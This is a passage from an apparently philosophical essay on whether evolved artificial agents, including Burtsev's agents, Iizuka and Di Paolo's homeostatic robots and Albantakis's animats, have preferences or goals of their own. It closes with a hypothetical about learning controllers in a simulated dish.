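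By this argument, we should not expect controllers in the dish to have preferences, because each has only one need and can only push in one direction or another. Burtsev's agents had to divide their energy between eating and mating, and when grass was fairly scarce, they avoided extinction only by responding to their own state. This result fits Spurrett's account, but three levels of food in one simple world are a weak test of it.

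### Preferences without a module

Each of Burtsev's agents contains a number that an observer could call hunger. In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) object to this way of modelling motives. They think a preference is a pattern in which behaviour keeps the agent's internal activity stable and that activity sustains the behaviour, so it isn't located in any one part of the agent. They measure a preference by how well a choice withstands interference.

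Researchers evolved a simulated robot with ten artificial neurons and sensors for two kinds of light, A and B. The connections between neurons changed only when a neuron's activity left certain ranges, much as the homeostat's switches step only when a magnet passes its limit. Each of the four neurons between the sensors and the motors had one range for approaching A and another for approaching B. After evolution, the researchers showed the robot 100 pairs of lights. It went to one of the lights every time, and its preference changed only four times. When the researchers stopped the connections from changing, the robot's preference stopped changing too.

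During a period when the robot favoured A, the researchers swapped the lights as it approached. If they did this early enough, it turned and went to A in its new position. If they did it late, when the robot was already close, the strong light from B drew it to B instead. They also removed A and left B in place. For most timings of the removal, the robot did not go to B, although it had been selected for approaching a light that appeared alone. Something other than the lights in front of it was therefore maintaining its preference.

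The robot shows clearly that a stable preference doesn't require a variable labelled "motivation", but it is weaker evidence that preferences in general have no location. The researchers chose which range of activity went with which light, and selected robots with a score that rewarded them for keeping to the right range. They also analysed only one successful robot. Spurrett doesn't believe in a central register of values either. He expects real preferences to be spread around the brain and partly duplicated, so the two sides disagree less about location than about whether any internal states represent values.

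### Causal structure

Both sides study what a system does, but Albantakis (2017) argues in *A Tale of Two Animats* that behaviour alone can't show whether a goal means anything to the system itself. She evolved small artificial creatures that had to catch falling blocks of one size and avoid blocks of another. Their networks had at most two sensors, two motors and four elements in between. After 60,000 generations, 13 of 50 populations had produced creatures that never made a mistake.

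In six of these 13 perfect creatures, some elements fed back into one another. In the rest, connections ran only from the sensors towards the motors. Albantakis compares the two kinds using integrated information theory. Its central quantity, Φ, roughly measures how much of the information in a system's own cause-and-effect structure is lost when the system is divided at its weakest point. Φ is zero for a one-way network, because at least one part of it is unaffected by the rest. It is above zero for elements that all influence one another.

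On this theory, only the elements with feedback form a single entity with its own boundary, and only an entity can have goals. Albantakis thinks real goals would also require a vast number of internal mechanisms, so neither kind of creature has any.

A controller in the dish would fail the theory's test however well it steers. Its readings pass through the weights to the motor, and feedback returns only through the outside world, so its Φ is zero. The theory would also define the unit without relying on the observer's choice, because it draws the boundary around the set of parts whose Φ is higher than that of any overlapping set.

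Albantakis accepts that a one-way network with enough elements could in principle perform any task, so it could behave exactly like a network with feedback. Someone who attributes goals in order to explain behaviour would then have no reason to credit only one of them with a goal. Her results do suggest an indirect link between behaviour and integration. Evolution produced more integrated networks on a harder task that required more memory, probably because feedback achieves the same results with fewer parts. Networks were selected by score in both tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether selection for persistence would have the same effect.

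### Changing the world within one lifetime

A more practical test is to change the environment during one controller's life, prevent any replacement, and see whether that controller adjusts. This separates the individual from its lineage and its population. The change has to make the old rule fail, so moving the food a little is not enough, but reversing a sensor is.

The controllers in World 3's frozen populations inevitably failed this test because they had fixed weights and no memory, and so had nothing to adjust.

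Iizuka and Di Paolo describe an earlier robot of Di Paolo's, from 2000, that passed the test. It had evolved under selection for approaching light and for keeping its neural activity within set limits. When Di Paolo inverted its vision, it stopped approaching the light and its activity left those limits. Its connections then changed until the activity was stable again, and it usually went back to approaching the light, although it had never experienced inverted vision during its evolution. This recovery was not guaranteed, because the connections stop changing as soon as the activity is stable, even if the robot is not heading towards the light.

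| System | Could one individual correct for a reversed sensor? | What stays fixed for life? | What did the selecting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller in the dish | No | Its steering rule | Lasting longer |
| Burtsev and colleagues' agent | No | Its response to hunger and food | Survival and mating |
| Ackley and Littman's learner | Probably, by learning | Its inherited ratings | Natural selection |
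| Bailey's Ent | Only with the others, through the shared policy | Its rewards | Survival, reproduction and a designed update rule |
| Di Paolo's robot | Usually | The limits on its neural activity | A score |

Ackley and Littman's learners come closest to acquiring goals of their own through selection for persistence alone. They can change their behaviour within a lifetime, and selection without a fitness score shaped the ratings they learn from. But that selection favoured ratings that led to reproduction as well as survival, so it was not for persistence alone.

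A learner of this kind may change how it seeks something without changing what it seeks. An animal that likes berries will learn a new route if someone moves them, but it may keep looking for them until it starves if they stop being nutritious. If it changes its methods to keep getting berries after they have stopped helping it survive, it is pursuing something different from what selection favoured. This is better evidence that the animal has a goal of its own than behaviour that always helps it survive, which an observer could attribute to selection alone.

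Selection in the dish could produce such controllers only if learning lengthened their lives. Suppose that their weights could change during life and that the food signal reversed many times in each lifetime. A controller with fixed weights would steer correctly about half the time. If it spent 74 per cent of that half near food and none of the other half, its occupancy would be 0.37, and it would last about 1.5 times as long as one that never got near food. A controller that could relearn, and lost a tenth of its time doing so, would have an occupancy of 0.67 and last about 2.7 times as long as one that never got near food. It couldn't learn from its clock, which it can't sense, but the dish provides a signal for the strength of the food source as well as its direction. A controller that changed its steering whenever the strength signal weakened would be treating a stronger signal as better,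 although nobody had programmed it to. If the food signal reversed only once in fifty lifetimes, mutation could adapt fixed weights between reversals, and the ability to learn would hardly lengthen a controller's life.
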